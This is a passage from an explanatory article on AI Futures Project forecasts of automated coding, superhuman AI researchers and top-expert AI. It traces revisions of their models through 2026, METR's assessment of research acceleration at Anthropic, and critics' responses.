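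The first stage is **automating coding**, which ends with the Automated Coder (AC). This stage still relies on METR's trend, but time horizons now grow with effective compute, the measure used in bio anchors, rather than just with time. Progress therefore slows if companies can't keep expanding their spending and research staff as quickly as before. Lifland now gave superexponential growth a 90% probability, twice his earlier figure, but with a wide range for how strong the effect would be.

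The second stage is **automating research taste**, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Better coding alone helps less and less, because a company's chips limit how many experiments it can run, however fast it writes them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research in the meantime.

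The third stage is the **intelligence explosion**, in which AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Better taste alone accelerates progress if M is greater than β. Lifland described M to AXRP as the number of tenfold increases in research effort that AI gains from each tenfold improvement in software efficiency, and β as the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed for the next such improvement.

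In an invented example where β is 2, each tenfold improvement requires a hundred times as much accumulated research as the last. If M is 3, each improvement also makes research a thousand times faster, so the next one takes about a tenth as long. If M is 1, research becomes only ten times faster, so the next improvement takes about ten times as long.

With the group's median settings, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In the others, AI can still reach superintelligence as the supply of chips grows, but more slowly.

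### Why full coding automation came out later

With every input set to its median, the old time horizon version had reached SC in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model reached SC in December 2031, a delay of between three and five years. The AI Futures Project traced the five-year difference to four causes:

- **Smaller AI speedups of research before SC: about two years.** The new model allowed for diminishing returns and assumed that AI would help less along the way. The interpolation bug explained about half of that second change.
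- **Revised inputs, mostly for time horizons: about one year.** AI's 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model's median settings predicted, which accounted for 0.6 years of this.
- **Slower growth in computing power and research staff: about one year.**
- **Limits on computation for experiments: about one year.** The old model had counted only researchers' labour as an input to better software.

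Most of the delay came from changes to the model, which the group said had affected its views more than new evidence about AI had. This is easy to miss in newspaper reports of a delayed AI apocalypse. The delay was also measured from the April 2025 model before any corrections. Lifland had already accounted for some of that model's problems in July, and his AGI median moved by only about two more years after that.

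He again adjusted the new model's results, moving the median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 (the group's later posts give early 2032). He expected the model to have unknown faults, though fewer than the previous model, and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than it did in the model. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

For TED-AI he moved the median earlier by a similar amount, because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He put the chance of going from AC to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

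His medians for AC and TED-AI were about three years apart, but he told AXRP that his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The time until AC and the time from AC to TED-AI could each turn out to be very long, and when two such times are added, the median of the total is longer than the sum of their medians.

The new model still depended heavily on METR's trend, which made Kokotajlo "quite nervous". With his settings, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed AC by five years, to 2034. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring the trend by about 2027, because it costs much more to build longer tasks and time humans doing them. Without those measurements, it might be impossible to tell whether growth was exponential or superexponential.

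### April 2026: a shorter estimated doubling time

By April 2026, Lifland had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from the 5.5 months he had assumed in December to 4.5 months, after reanalysing the data. The AI Futures Project had switched to a new version of METR's measurements, which showed faster growth than the old one, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend seen since 2024.

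His AC median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his TED-AI median came forward by about a year and a half. The change was bigger than he had expected. When he recorded the AXRP interview, after the release of Opus 4.6 but before the update, he thought his AGI median might soon move from 2035 to 2034.

The shorter doubling time probably doesn't explain the whole change. In December, Lifland's median assumption was that each doubling would be 8% easier than the last, so all future doublings together would take at most 12.5 times as long as the first. Cutting a month from the first doubling therefore saves about a year at most, if effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. The new AI systems also raised the starting point, which would save some more time. An earlier date also leaves less time for growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

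The AI Futures Project had other evidence that AI coding was becoming more useful outside tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. When the group graded AI 2027, it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did, but the group gave their opinions only a little weight because many others expected it later.

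Kokotajlo's AC median moved by a similar amount, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Lifland's new doubling time was 4.5 months, the same as in April 2025, before he raised it later that year. His coding forecast also returned to 2030, but it was now for AC, an easier milestone than SC.

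## August to November 2026: how much AI speeds up coding and research

In August 2026, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder (AC) from mid-2030 to January 2030, using a different kind of evidence than before. The AI Futures Project's earlier models relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full coding automation, and Lifland and his colleagues weren't sure that any finite one would. They added that people disagree strongly about how sharply the time horizon trend will bend upwards, which can greatly change the forecast.

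Their preferred input was now **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. Its main advantage is that the level needed for AC is less uncertain. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the time horizon a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years, a span of nearly 14 doublings. Even if the uplift at AC could be anything from 10x to 100x, that range would span only about 3.3 doublings. The disadvantage is that uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, so AI's current level is more uncertain.

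### Extrapolating coding uplift

The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves the extra speed that AI provides, which is zero when AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that AC would need an uplift of 20x. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

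log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

Kokotajlo's 2x was a compromise between very different estimates. METR's study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April survey. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. The table shows the result of using each figure with Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged.

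| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's study | May 2030 |
| 1.2x | High end of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's estimate | August 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

The doubling time also came partly from Anthropic's surveys. Over seven months, the average uplift that staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Some of the jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. Each month added to the doubling time delays AC by just over four months, so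 a doubling time of seven months would give February 2029.

Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct. If they exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, the estimate is too short. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report as weak evidence, citing its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

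The full AI Futures Model handles uplift in more detail, treating coding as a range of tasks of varying difficulty that AI gradually takes over. The forecaster enters today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates how capable AI must be to do all the tasks. Uplift grows roughly exponentially at first, then faster as AC approaches. The model's median uplift at AC is 32x. The authors thought the true figure was a little lower because the model doesn't account for AI's ability to complete coding tasks in less efficient ways than humans would.

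### Revenue, and why Lifland's date was later

The other new method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue by relating it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was about a year's progress. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses what a company's revenue would be when it first had an AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and the share of computing power a company devotes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected this to slow, so they assumed current growth of five to seven times a year.

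With Kokotajlo's inputs, the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for AC. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. The authors acknowledged that they might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs, so agreement between methods would be weaker evidence in his case.

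Lifland again set his AC median later than the model's because, as in December, he thought the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might hold AI back. The model implicitly assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, which may be too optimistic where AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data.

He also became slightly more optimistic about AI's research taste after preliminary results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. In those results, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as human experts, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

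Kokotajlo's AC median was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029, so Lifland's was still the latest of the three. These dates, and the ones given in November, assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

### Progress compared with AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each of the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened, and estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

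By August, the estimate had risen to 70–90%. Some of the rise came from new data, but the authors had also stopped counting old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. Dropping a large miss like the one on SWE-bench would raise the average even if AI had not sped up.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his median a month earlier because of this. The comparison is most useful if the scenario is wrong only about speed. That was hard to judge in August, because the scenario's most dramatic changes come after AI takes over coding. Some of its mid-2026 predictions had also failed outright. For instance, China had not combined its AI companies into one national project.

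### METR's study of Anthropic

The biggest influence on the November forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

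METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate relied on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

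That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

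Outsiders also can't reproduce the result from released models. Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. The steady acceleration becomes visible when the unreleased models are included.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

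The public report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter either.

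Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company had estimated that AI less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The agreement is only partial confirmation, since both organisations were using Anthropic's data.

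### The November update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. They estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7x speedup in AI progress from AI itself. Two calculations give roughly this figure. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would bring the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. If the causes instead multiply each other and the total speedup is rounded to two, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

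The result is much more sensitive to METR's estimate of total acceleration. With the same 80% share, the multiplying method gives an AI-driven speedup of about 1.2x if total acceleration is 1.3x, and about 2.4x if it is 3x. METR's estimate of 1.4x, based on models from all developers, gives a speedup of only about 1.3x.

A 1.7x speedup in overall progress is also a stronger claim than a 1.7x increase in employees' productivity. Computing power for experiments limits progress too, so AI would have to make employees much more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up overall progress by 1.7x.

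Even the most aggressive of the August models, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. On this measure, reality was now five months ahead of AI 2027. The August grading had put overall progress behind AI 2027, but that grading averaged many measures, including revenue and benchmark scores.

The authors used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

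| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
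| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the model's existing assumptions but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. In the typical remaining future, AI's research taste equalled that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Requiring a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 made the date later because it implied that the speedup had been growing more slowly.

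The February 2027 date deserves less weight than the model's detail might suggest, because the method relies on simulations that were unlikely under the model. Their unusual assumptions may be wrong even though they produce the right speedup for one month. The authors looked for what had gone wrong in the model, but described their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

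The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks in the table. Several rely on METR's estimate and others on what Anthropic or its staff reported, so an error in Anthropic's data could move most of the dates together. Some of the simple methods are cautious in that they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.

All the authors now thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Lifland's median for AC, an easier milestone, had been January 2030, so his SAR forecast became at least two years earlier in less than three months. The group put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. They said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

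### Was the change overdue?

Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when something happens.

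He also thought people should have made a large part of the change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying that AI was speeding up their research. In late September, for example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. Lifland could not have used that figure in August, but he had the April survey, in which Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x. Discounting the survey was reasonable given how poorly people judge their own productivity. Other informed forecasters were surprised too, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

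### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later questioned them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by 1.24x with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would also have good reason to buy more experimental compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of each chip.

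Tadepalli expects experimental compute to matter about as much as AI's help to researchers. If the two contributed equally to a doubling of the rate of progress, each would account for about 1.4x, well below the 1.7x that the November update attributes to AI. This objection is plausible but hard to test without Anthropic's figures. If AI's help prompted the extra spending on compute, that would also affect the forecast, because a company can't keep adding chips as easily as it can deploy better AI.

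Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers enough to explain the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI sped up their work by as much as 12x in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In Greenblatt's model, a 7x speedup of researchers' work gives an overall speedup of only about 1.6x. But Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than losing its best AI. He suspects that the researchers would reject those trades.

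OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI speeds up their work by only about 1.3x and overall progress by 1.10x to 1.12x. He thinks the real effect is only slightly larger.

This is a better question than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would give up. But it measures the advantage over GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 provided. It also concerns a company other than Anthropic. The survey makes a 7x speedup at Anthropic hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the true figure is as low as 1.3x. If AI's help is that small, either something else must explain most of the acceleration METR measured, or the measurement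 must be too high.

Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recent success as further evidence for this. He had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better AI for their own research, but DeepMind's new Gemini models had largely closed the gap in public releases. DeepMind's reported research automation also looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic's. He accepts that there is probably still a gap between the companies' unreleased models, which limits how much can be inferred from public releases.

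### From AI research to everything else

METR's study covers AI research, but Lifland's AGI forecasts are about TED-AI, which must also match top experts in other fields. People with long timelines often argue that AI companies will struggle to collect enough data in those fields, however good AI becomes at research. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. He notes that METR's report contains no evidence against it.

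Mowshowitz expects the step from SAR to TED-AI to be short, because a company with a SAR could use it to build better AI. This argument is reasonable where progress depends mainly on better algorithms, but weaker where AI has to learn from slow events in the outside world, such as clinical trials or court cases, which faster research doesn't speed up. This objection doesn't change the forecast of SAR in 2027, but it is a good reason to put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 towards the lower end of the group's range.
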